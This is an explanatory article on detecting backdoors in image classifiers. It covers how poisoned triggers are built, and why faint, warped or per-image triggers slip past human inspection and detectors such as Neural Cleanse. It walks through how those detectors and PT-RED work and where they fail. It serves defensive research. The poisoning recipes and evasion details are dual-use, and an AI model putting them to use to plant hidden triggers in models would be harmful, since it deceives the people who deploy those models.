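# Detecting backdoors in image classifiers when the trigger's size and transparency are unknown

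## What is a backdoored image classifier, and what can a defender check?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network today, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of traffic sign. A backdoored classifier handles ordinary pictures normally but gives an answer chosen by an attacker whenever a picture contains a particular change, called the trigger. A trigger can be a small opaque sticker, a faint pattern over the whole picture, or a change that a second program computes separately for each picture. The target class is the class the attacker wants the classifier to assign to pictures with the trigger.

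Anyone who downloads a backdoored model and tests it will find that it works, because none of the test pictures contains the trigger. The defender has to determine whether a model has a backdoor, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like. A search for small patches may miss a faint pattern that covers every pixel, and vice versa. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proposed Adaptive Adversarial Probe (A2P) for this situation in *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*. A2P disturbs clean pictures over regions of different sizes and at different strengths, then checks whether the model's mistakes are concentrated in one class.

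### From pixels to a class

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, with one per pixel if it is grey and three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. Layers of arithmetic turn this list into one raw score for each class, called a logit (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights, and there may be millions of them. A last step, the softmax function, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Users read these as probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest one.

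A training algorithm runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Any regularity in the training pictures that helps reduce the loss can end up in the weights, including one that an attacker put there.

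### BadNets

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They worked first with MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training pictures, put one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and added them to the training set. Then they trained an ordinary network on the mixture. They had checked that this corner is dark in every genuine picture, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor.

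Gu and colleagues did this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On clean pictures, the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% of a network without a backdoor, and some were slightly below it. On triggered pictures, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The attack worked even when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training set. This share is called the poisoning rate, and later attacks have succeeded with much lower rates.

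The attacker in this experiment could tamper with the training procedure, but mostly didn't need to. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write the loss on a poisoned training set as a sum over the clean pictures plus a sum over the poisoned ones. Minimising the total favours weights that fit the labels of both groups, and a network of normal size has enough capacity to fit both. They also define the attack success rate as the share of triggered test pictures that the model assigns to the target class, excluding pictures that belong to that class, since the model should put them there anyway.

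A second experiment used American traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. All three backdoored models classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Retraining did not reliably remove the effect. After the researchers retrained the final layers of one backdoored model on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a clean model retrained the same way, the trigger reduced accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

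A defender who can read a network's weights may still be unable to find a backdoor in them. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues saw filters in the first layer that responded to the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks they saw no such filters, but found groups of neurons in a later layer that fired only when the trigger was present. They found those neurons by comparing the network's activity on clean and triggered pictures, which a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot do.

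### What the defender has

The defender is usually a user who has downloaded a finished model or paid someone else to train it. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a detector, assumes that the defender does not know whether an attack took place, has no information about the trigger and cannot see the training set, which may be proprietary or lost. It also assumes that the defender has no clean classifier for the same task. A defender who had one could just use it, and could also measure how a clean model scores on a given test, which would make it far easier to decide which scores are suspicious. MM-BD needs no clean images, but most methods assume the defender has a small set of clean, correctly labelled images from every class. In one test, five images per class were enough for A2P to keep its detection accuracy at 90% or better.

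A2P also requires full access to the network, which Guo and colleagues call the "white-box" case. A defender who has the weights can compute how a small change to any pixel would alter any class score, and use this to search efficiently for damaging changes. In the "black-box" case, the defender can only submit pictures and read the answers.

This job, post-training detection, is easy to confuse with two others. Someone who trains a model can inspect the training pictures and remove suspicious ones, such as a stop sign with the wrong label, but someone who downloads the model doesn't have those pictures. Someone who runs a model can screen each incoming picture for a trigger, but the screening has to be fast enough not to delay, say, a car, and the first triggered picture may arrive at the moment of the attack. Post-training detection happens before anyone relies on the model, so it can be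 slower, but it has to work without any triggered pictures. If the check flags the model, the user can look for another one or try to repair it.

Users already measure a classifier's accuracy on held-out images, but this check does not reveal a backdoor. Gu and colleagues designed their attack to pass it. In their threat model, the user accepts any network that reaches an agreed accuracy on clean images, and the attacker's network does so.

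### Three meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" is common in this literature and has at least three senses. In one sense, a trigger or perturbation is universal if the same one works on many different pictures, as the bright corner pixel in *BadNets* does. This excludes triggers that a program computes separately for each picture.

The word "universal" in the A2P paper's title describes the detection, despite the word order, meaning that the method is supposed to work whatever type of trigger the attacker chose. An earlier title of the MM-BD paper, "Universal post-training backdoor detection", uses the word in the same sense. "Type-agnostic" is a less ambiguous name for a detector that makes no assumption about how the trigger gets into the image.

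The remaining sense concerns how many classes the attacker can target. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, built backdoors that can send any picture to any class, whereas the usual attack has one target class. Each class has its own trigger, for example a black-and-white grid that encodes a string of 30 bits. Classes with similar visual features share bits, so learning the trigger for one class helps the network learn the others. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reached an average success rate of 80.1% across all classes by poisoning 0.16% of the training set, and 95.5% by poisoning 0.39%.

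An attack of that kind is also hard for a type-agnostic detector to catch, because a detector can work for any type of trigger and still depend on the number of target classes. Many detectors look for one class that stands out from the rest, and if every class is a target, there may not be one. Gu and colleagues had already built a simpler version, in which the trigger makes the classifier label each digit as the next one up. The classifier mislabelled more than 99% of triggered pictures.

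### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

Honest classifiers also make mistakes that an attacker can provoke. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, δ, to a picture x that makes the model give a wrong answer:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x + δ) is the model's answer for the changed picture, y is the correct label, ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong class and untargeted if it aims for any wrong class. A2P uses untargeted attacks.

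A trigger works because someone planted a response to it during training, while an adversarial perturbation exploits weaknesses that the trained model already has. An adversarial perturbation is usually designed for one image and has little effect on others, but universal adversarial perturbations are single patterns that fool a model without a backdoor on many images. A defender who finds a pattern that misleads the model on many images has therefore not yet proved that there is a backdoor.

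How big is a change? There are several answers, and they disagree. Most of the usual measures belong to one family, the p-norms: take the size of the change at each pixel, raise it to the power p, add up over all the pixels and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ₁), and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean distance (ℓ₂). As p grows without limit only the largest single change matters (ℓ∞). The so-called ℓ₀ measure just counts the pixels that changed at all. Take a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels and compare a small opaque patch with a faint pattern over the whole of it:

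| Change | ℓ₀ (pixels changed) | ℓ₁ (total change) | ℓ₂ (Euclidean) | ℓ∞ (largest change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch, each pixel changed by 1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| All 1,024 pixels changed by 0.05 | 1,024 | 51.2 | 1.6 | 0.05 |

The patch is a much smaller change than the faint pattern by the first two measures, but a larger one by the last two. The designer's choice of norm therefore determines which kind of trigger a detector looks for when it searches for "a small trigger". Budgets in this field nearly always refer to ℓ∞, and researchers often write them as fractions of 255 because image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel's brightness change by up to about 3% of the full range.

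The common way to find an adversarial perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the clean picture, or from a random point close to it, and computes the gradient of the loss: for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then shifts every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Any pixel that has now strayed further than ε from its original value goes back to the limit (this is the projection). Then the whole procedure repeats from the new picture:

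next picture = project(current picture + α × sign(gradient))

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss when used as an attack. It takes many small steps instead of the single large step used by the older fast gradient sign method, and it finds adversarial pictures much more reliably. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still presents PGD as the standard benchmark attack. For A2P, Wang and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.001. If the attack starts from the clean picture, these steps can move a pixel by at most 0.04, or roughly 10/255, so a larger perturbation budget has no effect unless the attacker takes larger steps or more of them.

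### The anomaly index

Since PGD can fool honest models as well, a wrong answer is poor evidence of a backdoor. Most detectors compare classes with each other instead. They compute one score per class and ask whether any class is far out of line, on the assumption that most classes are not targets. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, a detector that reconstructs a candidate trigger for each class, made one way of doing this popular, and A2P uses it too:

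anomaly index = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the score of one class, and the median is taken over the scores of all classes. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the scores' distances from that median.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and each class's score is the number of pixels a patch must cover to make the classifier assign pictures of other classes to it. The scores are 20, 22, 21, 23, 19, 24, 22, 20, 21 and 5. Their median is 21. The distances from the median are 1, 1, 0, 2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 16, and the median of these distances is 1, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. The last class's anomaly index is 16 / (1.4826 × 1), or about 10.8. A patch needs only five pixels to reach that class but around twenty to reach any other, which is the kind of shortcut a backdoor would create.

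The mean and standard deviation would work less well here because the odd score lowers the mean to 19.7 and raises the standard deviation to 5.1, which leaves the suspicious class only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. With ten classes, no outlier can be more than 3 standard deviations away, however extreme it is. A single extreme score barely changes the MAD. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution, so an index of 2 corresponds to roughly two standard deviations.

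Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its score is below the median. Without the second condition, it would flag the class with score 24 in this example, whose index is 3 / 1.4826 = 2.02. But a class that is unusually hard to reach is no sign of a backdoor. If the score instead counted how many disturbed pictures the classifier assigns to each class, unusually high scores would be suspicious.

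A threshold of 2 is also less strict than it sounds, because the rule applies to every class. If clean scores were normal and independent, each would fall more than two units below the median about 2.3% of the time. The chance of at least one doing so would be about 21% with ten classes and 63% with 43. Real scores don't fit these assumptions exactly, but false alarms do occur. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 harmless classes along with the real target. The thresholds that Wang and colleagues set for A2P rise with the number of classes, from 3.5 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) to 6.5 on GTSRB (43 German traffic signs) and 10.0 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). A defender who has no clean models for the same task would struggle to choose such thresholds.

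### How to judge a detector

Researchers evaluate a detector on models they already know to be backdoored or clean. The A2P evaluation used 60 backdoored and 60 clean models for each attack on each dataset. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every model has a detection rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a model can raise both rates and never lowers either.

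Backdoors are presumably rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. If a collection of 1,000 models contains ten backdoored ones, a detector might catch nine of them. With a 2% false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 20 clean models, so roughly one in three flagged models would be backdoored. With a 10% rate, it would flag 99 clean models, and one in twelve flagged models would be backdoored.

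Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three backdoored models have anomaly indices of 9, 4 and 3, and three clean ones have 5, 2 and 1. The backdoored model has the higher index in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. A threshold of 2.5 would catch all three backdoors and flag one clean model, while a threshold of 6 would catch one backdoor and flag no clean models. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it measures how well the scores separate the two groups, not the detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold a defender uses.

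The A2P paper reports AUROC and "detection accuracy" for a collection of 120 models, 60 of them backdoored. The accuracy figures are most likely detection rates, meaning the share of backdoored models that were flagged, because nearly all the figures are multiples of one sixtieth. They can hardly be the share of all 120 models judged correctly, since Neural Cleanse gets 6.7% against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, and a detector that never flagged anything would be right about half the time. The main results include no false-alarm rates. Wang and colleagues cite A2P's average AUROC of 0.958 as a sign that it does not achieve its detections by wrongly flagging clean models. That AUROC gives some reassurance about how A2P ranks the models, but it does not show how many of the 60 clean ones exceeded the threshold.

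## Why do triggers differ in size and transparency?

An attacker needs a trigger that the network learns reliably, that people overlook and that is easy to add to a picture. These aims conflict, so attackers compromise in different ways. People overlook a small opaque patch because it covers little of the picture, and a faint pattern over the whole picture because it changes each pixel only slightly. Other triggers shift the picture's own pixels or differ from picture to picture.

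### How a trigger gets into the picture

In the formulas below, x is the clean picture, x̃ is the picture with the trigger, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The simplest trigger is a patch that replaces whatever lies under it, such as the yellow square in BadNets:

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u

Here u contains the patch, and the mask m is 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The sum of the mask's values is the patch's area in pixels, which the attacker keeps small.

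Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, proposed mixing a pattern k into every pixel instead:

x̃ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

A trigger's visibility depends on its pattern as well as the blend ratio α, which lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.2, a mid-grey pixel (0.5) under a white part of the pattern (1) becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a pattern of random noise. At α = 0.2, they could clearly see the cartoon, like a watermark, but the noise was hard to notice.

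They also blended patterns into only part of a picture, such as a pair of glasses on a face. A single formula covers all these cases:

x̃ = (1 − α·m) ⊙ x + α·m ⊙ k

The mask m controls the trigger's size and the blend ratio α controls its transparency, so an attacker can combine any size with any transparency. Setting α to 1 gives an opaque patch, and setting m to 1 everywhere gives a blend over the whole picture.

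Some papers report a trigger's blend ratio and others its transparency, which is one minus the blend ratio. The blend ratios of 0.02 to 0.2 that Chen and colleagues used in training are therefore transparencies of 0.98 to 0.8. The two measures are easy to confuse. The first version of the A2P paper, *Adaptive Perturbation Generation for Multiple Backdoors Detection* (2022), lists "transparency ratios" of 0.9 and 0.95 for its two blended triggers. The 0.95 almost certainly stands for a blend ratio of 0.05, since the paper describes these triggers as imperceptible to humans. But the paper's formula is x̃ = x + t ⊙ Δ, where Δ is the trigger and t is its "transparency", so t = 0.95 would add the trigger at 95% of full strength and obscure most pictures.

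An additive trigger leaves the original picture at full strength and adds a fixed pattern v:

x̃ = clip(x + v)

An additive trigger adds a pattern v to the picture, and the clip function moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. Attackers usually keep the Euclidean size of v small. In the MM-BD paper, Wang and colleagues tested a faint chessboard pattern over the whole picture and a change to a single pixel. An additive trigger makes the same change to every picture except where values are clipped, while blending changes each pixel by α(k − x), which depends on the picture's own pixel value x.

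Triggers can be even fainter. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that overwrites the lowest of the eight bits in each pixel value with the trigger, which changes the value by at most 1/255. With 4% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time.

### Triggers without a fixed pattern

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a slight distortion of the picture as the trigger. They write it as x̃ = W(x, M), where W is the warping operation and M, the warping field, gives a small shift for each pixel. To create M, they:

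1. draw a random horizontal and vertical shift for each point on a coarse grid of k by k points;
2. rescale these shifts so that their average size equals a chosen strength s;
3. interpolate smoothly between the grid points to get a shift for every pixel;
4. limit any shift that would reach beyond the edge of the picture.

Each pixel of the new picture then takes its value from the shifted position in the old one. Nguyen and Tran set k = 4 and s = 0.5 and used the same field for every picture. With a 10% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on each of their four datasets.

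The field is fixed, but the change it makes to pixel values depends on the picture. A small shift changes a pixel's value by roughly the shift times the steepness of the brightness at that point, so a patch of plain sky hardly changes, while the edge of a traffic sign changes noticeably. No single pattern added to every picture can therefore reproduce this effect exactly.

When Nguyen and Tran trained a network on warped pictures in the ordinary way, it learned small pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, and Neural Cleanse could detect the backdoor. They therefore warped another 20% of the training pictures with randomly altered warping fields and kept the correct labels. This taught the network to respond only to the chosen warp, but the method requires an attacker who controls the training.

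The same two researchers had earlier built a trigger that differs for every picture. In the attack that Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, describe, a second network g reads the clean picture and produces the trigger for it:

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, with (m, p) = g(x)

The formula is the same as for a patch, except that the pattern p now depends on the picture x. The attacker trains g and the classifier together. Without a further constraint, g would produce the same trigger for every picture, so the attacker adds a penalty, ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖, which is large when two different pictures x and x′ receive similar triggers. During training, the attacker also puts triggers made for one picture into another and keeps the second picture's correct label, so that a trigger works only on the picture it was made for.

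On CIFAR-10, the classifier assigned a picture to the target class 99.3% of the time when the picture carried the trigger made for it. When the trigger had been made for a different picture, the classifier still gave the correct answer 88.2% of the time. A defender who recovered one of these triggers would therefore learn little by pasting it onto other pictures.

### What each choice costs the attacker

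Faint triggers are harder to learn, especially from few examples. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues measured this with ten attacks on four datasets. When they poisoned 0.3% of Tiny-ImageNet, the BadNets patch succeeded 94% of the time, WaNet 88% and a full-picture blend 84%. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of brightness levels in a picture, succeeded only 5% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 5%, all four exceeded 98%.

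The main drawback of a faint trigger is that it requires more poisoned pictures, not that it lowers the final success rate. It can also make the success rate less predictable. When Tajalli and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with five different random seeds, WaNet's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, while the rates for the patch, the blend and BppAttack each varied by less than half a percentage point. Nguyen and Tran found that if the warp is too weak, the poisoned pictures act like clean pictures with wrong labels during training, which makes the attack less effective.

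A trigger's size also affects how easily a model learns it. Chen and colleagues added poisoned pictures to a face-recognition system's training set of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. They blended glasses into the poisoned faces at a ratio of 0.2 and later used opaque glasses to set off the backdoor. With 57 poisoned pictures, medium-sized purple sunglasses worked more than 90% of the time, but large black-framed glasses worked 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they covered more of the face around the eyes.

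An attacker can use a different transparency in training than at test time. In one experiment, 115 training pictures had the noise pattern blended in at a ratio of 0.2. The attack then succeeded 54% of the time on test pictures with the same ratio, and 97% of the time at a ratio of 0.5. An attacker can therefore keep the trigger faint in the training set, where it is harder to notice, and use a stronger version at test time. The trigger strength reported for an attack may describe only one of these stages.

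An attacker's need to avoid human inspection depends on who trains the model. According to Guo and colleagues, an attacker who only contributes pictures to someone else's training set needs poisoned pictures that are as hard as possible to distinguish from clean ones. An attacker who trains the model can use conspicuous poisoned pictures, though the triggered pictures they submit later may still need to escape notice.

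Nguyen and Tran tested how well people spot different triggers. For each of five attacks, they made triggered copies of 25 traffic-sign pictures and asked 40 people to sort the 50 originals and copies into genuine and altered ones. People mistook 38.6% of the warped pictures for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of the patched pictures and 1.4% of the blended ones. Random guessing would give 50%. The participants had been taught how each attack worked, so an unsuspecting inspector would probably miss more. The blended figure applies only to the pattern and ratio they tested.

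Finally, the attacker has to apply the trigger, and a Post-it on a stop sign or a pair of glasses is easy to apply. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing real glasses from five angles. To test each person, they trained on real photographs of the other four together with digitally edited pictures. With real sunglasses, 40 poisoned pictures gave a 100% success rate for two of the five people. For the other three, the rate stayed below 100% even with 200.

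An attacker usually needs access to the digital file to add a pattern over the whole picture, which Chen and colleagues give as the main practical drawback of full-picture blending. A trigger computed for each picture is presumably even harder to use on a physical object, because the attacker would have to know exactly what the camera will record. However, in a small test of WaNet, Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the attack still worked on 96% of them, although the warp had been applied digitally.

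### No single norm makes every trigger small

A larger patch makes it harder still for a defender to search for "small" triggers. On the grey 32 by 32 picture used earlier, a patch of 14 × 14 pixels covers 196 of the 1,024 pixels, or 19% of the picture. Here it is beside the earlier 3 × 3 patch and faint pattern (a blend at transparency 0.95), each as a white trigger on a black picture, which gives the largest possible change:

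| Trigger | ℓ₀ (pixels changed) | ℓ∞ (largest change) | ℓ₂ (Euclidean) | Mask total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 opaque patch | 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Full-picture blend, transparency 0.95 | 1,024 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 51.2 |
| 14 × 14 opaque patch | 196 | 1 | 14 | 196 |

The mask total is the sum of α·m over all pixels. An opaque patch adds 1 for each pixel it covers, and the blend adds 0.05 for each of the 1,024 pixels. In this extreme case, the mask total equals the total change, ℓ₁. On ordinary pictures the changes are smaller, because a white trigger hardly alters a pixel that is already light, but the mask total stays the same.

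A limit high enough to include the large patch as well as the other two triggers also allows full-picture changes far stronger than the faint blend. An ℓ₀ limit would have to be 1,024 pixels and an ℓ∞ limit would have to be 1, and either would allow any picture to turn into any other. An ℓ₂ limit of 14 would allow a change of 14/32, or about 0.44, at every pixel. A mask total of 196 would allow a blend ratio of 0.19 over the whole picture, about the ratio at which Chen and colleagues could plainly see the cartoon.

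Measurements on real pictures show the same disagreement. On CIFAR-10, whose colour pictures have three values per pixel, Tajalli and colleagues obtained these figures:

| Attack | ℓ₁ (total change) | ℓ₂ (Euclidean) | ℓ∞ (largest change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 13.2 | 2.84 | 0.81 |
| WaNet | 46.5 | 1.42 | 0.17 |
| Full-picture blend | 230 | 4.92 | 0.19 |

The patch trigger changes the image least in total, but it makes the largest change at any single point. WaNet's trigger is the smallest by Euclidean distance.

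### Faint in the picture, conspicuous in the network

The size of a trigger in the picture also says little about the traces it leaves inside the model. Tajalli and colleagues compared attacks in three places: the pixels, the features (the network's internal description of a picture just before it chooses a class) and the weights. For each place they combined several measurements into a percentile from 0 to 1, where 0 means the smallest trace among the models they tested on the same dataset. Six of their ten attacks show the range:

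| Attack | Pixels | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Full-picture blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Of the ten attacks, BppAttack changes the picture the least, but its traces inside the network are about as large as those of the crude BadNets patch. The silhouette score, one of the feature measurements, is close to 1 when clean and poisoned pictures form separate clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, it was 0.50 for BppAttack and 0.51 for BadNets. Adap-Patch and Grond, which have the lowest scores in the other two columns, were designed to reduce those traces. Adap-Patch makes triggered pictures resemble clean ones in the features, and Grond prevents a few parts of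 the network from becoming unusually sensitive.

A weak backdoor can look stealthy because the network never learned it well. Adap-Patch succeeded at least 60% of the time in only two of its eight configurations. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the weaker backdoors, and the same attacks still had the smallest traces in each place. They also trained Adap-Patch 14 more times in its most successful configuration. In all 15 runs, its silhouette score was below the lowest score among 28 models with other attacks.

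They then checked whether different measurements rank the attacks in the same order, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Pixel measurements agreed fairly well with each other, with an average correlation of 0.69. The correlation was −0.09 between pixel and feature measurements, and −0.28 between pixel and weight measurements.

The negative correlation between traces in the pixels and traces in the weights suggests that making a trigger fainter tends to leave larger traces in the weights, which is the trade-off in the paper's title. The evidence for this is weaker than the title implies. With all the datasets pooled, the correlation was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship. There is much stronger evidence that traces in one place poorly predict traces in another.

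A defender cannot simply use these measurements as a detector, because nearly all of them require the trigger or the poisoned training pictures. The one exception needs only the model's weights and estimates how strongly any single channel, one of the parallel filters in a layer, can amplify a change in its input. On CIFAR-10, this estimate was 6.1 for the clean model and between 6.3 and 6.6 for models with the BadNets, blend and WaNet backdoors at a 5% poisoning rate. Retraining the same kind of backdoored model with a different random seed typically changed the estimate by about 17%, more than the gap between these backdoored models and the clean one.

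## How do detectors built for one kind of trigger work, and what do they miss?

A defender who has never seen the trigger can try to reconstruct it from the model, a method called trigger inversion. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign clean pictures to that class. A class that needs far less change than the others is suspicious. Before starting, the defender has to decide how the change may alter a picture and how to measure its size.

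### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse dates from 2019, and researchers still test new attacks against it, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026). It searches for a patch. Wang and colleagues describe a candidate patch by a mask and a pattern, as in the formula for an attacker's patch, but they let the mask take any value between 0 and 1, because gradient methods need a quantity they can change gradually. To examine one class t, it does the following:

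1. It applies the current mask and pattern to a batch of clean pictures.
2. It computes the cross-entropy loss for class t, which is low when the model assigns the altered pictures to t, and adds λ times the sum of the mask's values (its ℓ₁ norm).
3. It adjusts the mask and the pattern to reduce this total, and repeats from step 1.
4. Along the way it raises or lowers the weight λ, so that the mask shrinks as far as possible while more than 99% of the pictures still go to t.

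The result is one mask per class. Neural Cleanse compares the mask totals using the anomaly index and flags any class whose mask is abnormally small.

This works because the attacker's own trigger sends pictures from every class to the target. The smallest mask that does so can't be larger than the trigger, and it is often smaller. In a traffic-sign model with a white 4 × 4 square as the trigger, the attacker's mask totalled 16 and the recovered mask 14.7. In a face-recognition model with a trigger designed to excite particular neurons, the original covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered mask totalled 311 and lay in a different part of the picture. The search therefore finds a small mask that sends pictures to the target class, but that mask need not look like the attacker's trigger. All six backdoored models in the original evaluation had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts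 stayed below 2.

Neural Cleanse assumes that all pictures share the same trigger and that it is small compared with the masks that clean classes need. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, detection failed once the white square used as a trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture, because the target's mask was then about as large as the others. The limit was 18% on MNIST but 39% in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people. Wang and colleagues explain that clean classes need larger masks when there are more classes, so a larger trigger can still be detected. Comparing mask sizes also requires most classes to be clean. On GTSRB, the comparison became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoor.

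The other assumption is that the same trigger works on pictures from every class. An attacker can break this assumption by training the backdoor to respond only to pictures from one source class, such as stop signs. No small mask will then move the other classes' pictures to the target. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), Neural Cleanse detected three faint triggers that worked on pictures from any class, but it missed all four backdoors that had a single source class. The missed backdoors' highest anomaly indices were between 1.22 and 1.80, below the threshold of 2.

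Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which worked in a test on MNIST but multiplies the number of searches by roughly the number of classes. Searching once per target class already took 14.6 seconds per class on the model that recognizes 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total. They cut that total to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the most suspicious ones, plus a random sample for comparison.

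### PT-RED: faint patterns added to the picture

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, built a detector, called PT-RED in later papers, for faint additive triggers. For each pair of a source class s and a target class t, it starts with a perturbation v of zero and adds v, without a mask, to clean pictures of class s. It then adjusts v to raise the average probability of t, and stops as soon as the model assigns 80% of the pictures to t. It records the Euclidean size of v as the pair's result. Because each search uses pictures from only one class, the detector can handle backdoors that have a single source class.

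Ten classes give 90 such pairs. PT-RED turns each size into a score r = 1/size, so that an unusually small perturbation gets a high score, and estimates how the scores of clean pairs are distributed. It then computes the probability that the highest of all the scores would be at least as high as the one observed if there were no backdoor:

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

Here K is the number of classes, r_max is the highest score, and G(r) is the probability that a clean pair scores no more than r. PT-RED flags the model if p is below 0.05. The exponent accounts for the number of pairs. With 90 pairs, if only one clean pair in 1,000 would score above r_max, then p = 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 0.09, which is too high to flag the model.

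A single target class can be part of at most K − 1 suspicious pairs, so with ten classes PT-RED leaves out the nine highest scores when it estimates G, and corrects for their absence. When Xiang and colleagues used all 90 scores, detection rates fell from 92–100% to 44–52%, because the backdoor's own scores made high scores look normal.

They tested 25 CIFAR-10 models of each type. The chessboard pattern raised every other pixel by about 0.005, little more than one brightness step out of 255:

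| Models | Flagged by PT-RED | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four altered pixels, one source class | 92% | 36% |
| Chessboard, one source class | 92% | 16% |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 100% | 100% |
| Clean | 0% | 16% |

In these figures, a backdoored model counts as detected only if the detector also identified the correct target class and, for PT-RED, a correct source class. Neural Cleanse found every chessboard backdoor when all nine other classes were sources. With one source class, it wrongly flagged clean models at least as often as it found chessboard backdoors.

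PT-RED can also find an additive trigger that is larger than necessary. Xiang and colleagues trained another 25 models with a stronger chessboard of Euclidean size 1.2, which was hardly smaller than the average perturbation for clean pairs, 1.24. PT-RED still detected all 25 backdoors because the models had learned to respond to much weaker versions of the pattern. The chessboards it recovered had an average size of only 0.10.

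A patch, by contrast, overwrites the pixels under it, so the change differs from picture to picture. The change is also large by Euclidean distance. The BadNets patch that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 had a size of 2.84, more than twice what PT-RED needed for clean pairs. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a patch would not stand out even if the search found it. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, PT-RED detected a patch backdoor only when they searched for a perturbation inside the network instead of in the pixels.

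### Visible objects in a restricted area

For visible triggers, the same research group fixed the area and measured how many pictures a change within it could redirect, instead of looking for the smallest change that redirects most pictures. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) describe this method in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* and call the result the maximum achievable misclassification fraction.

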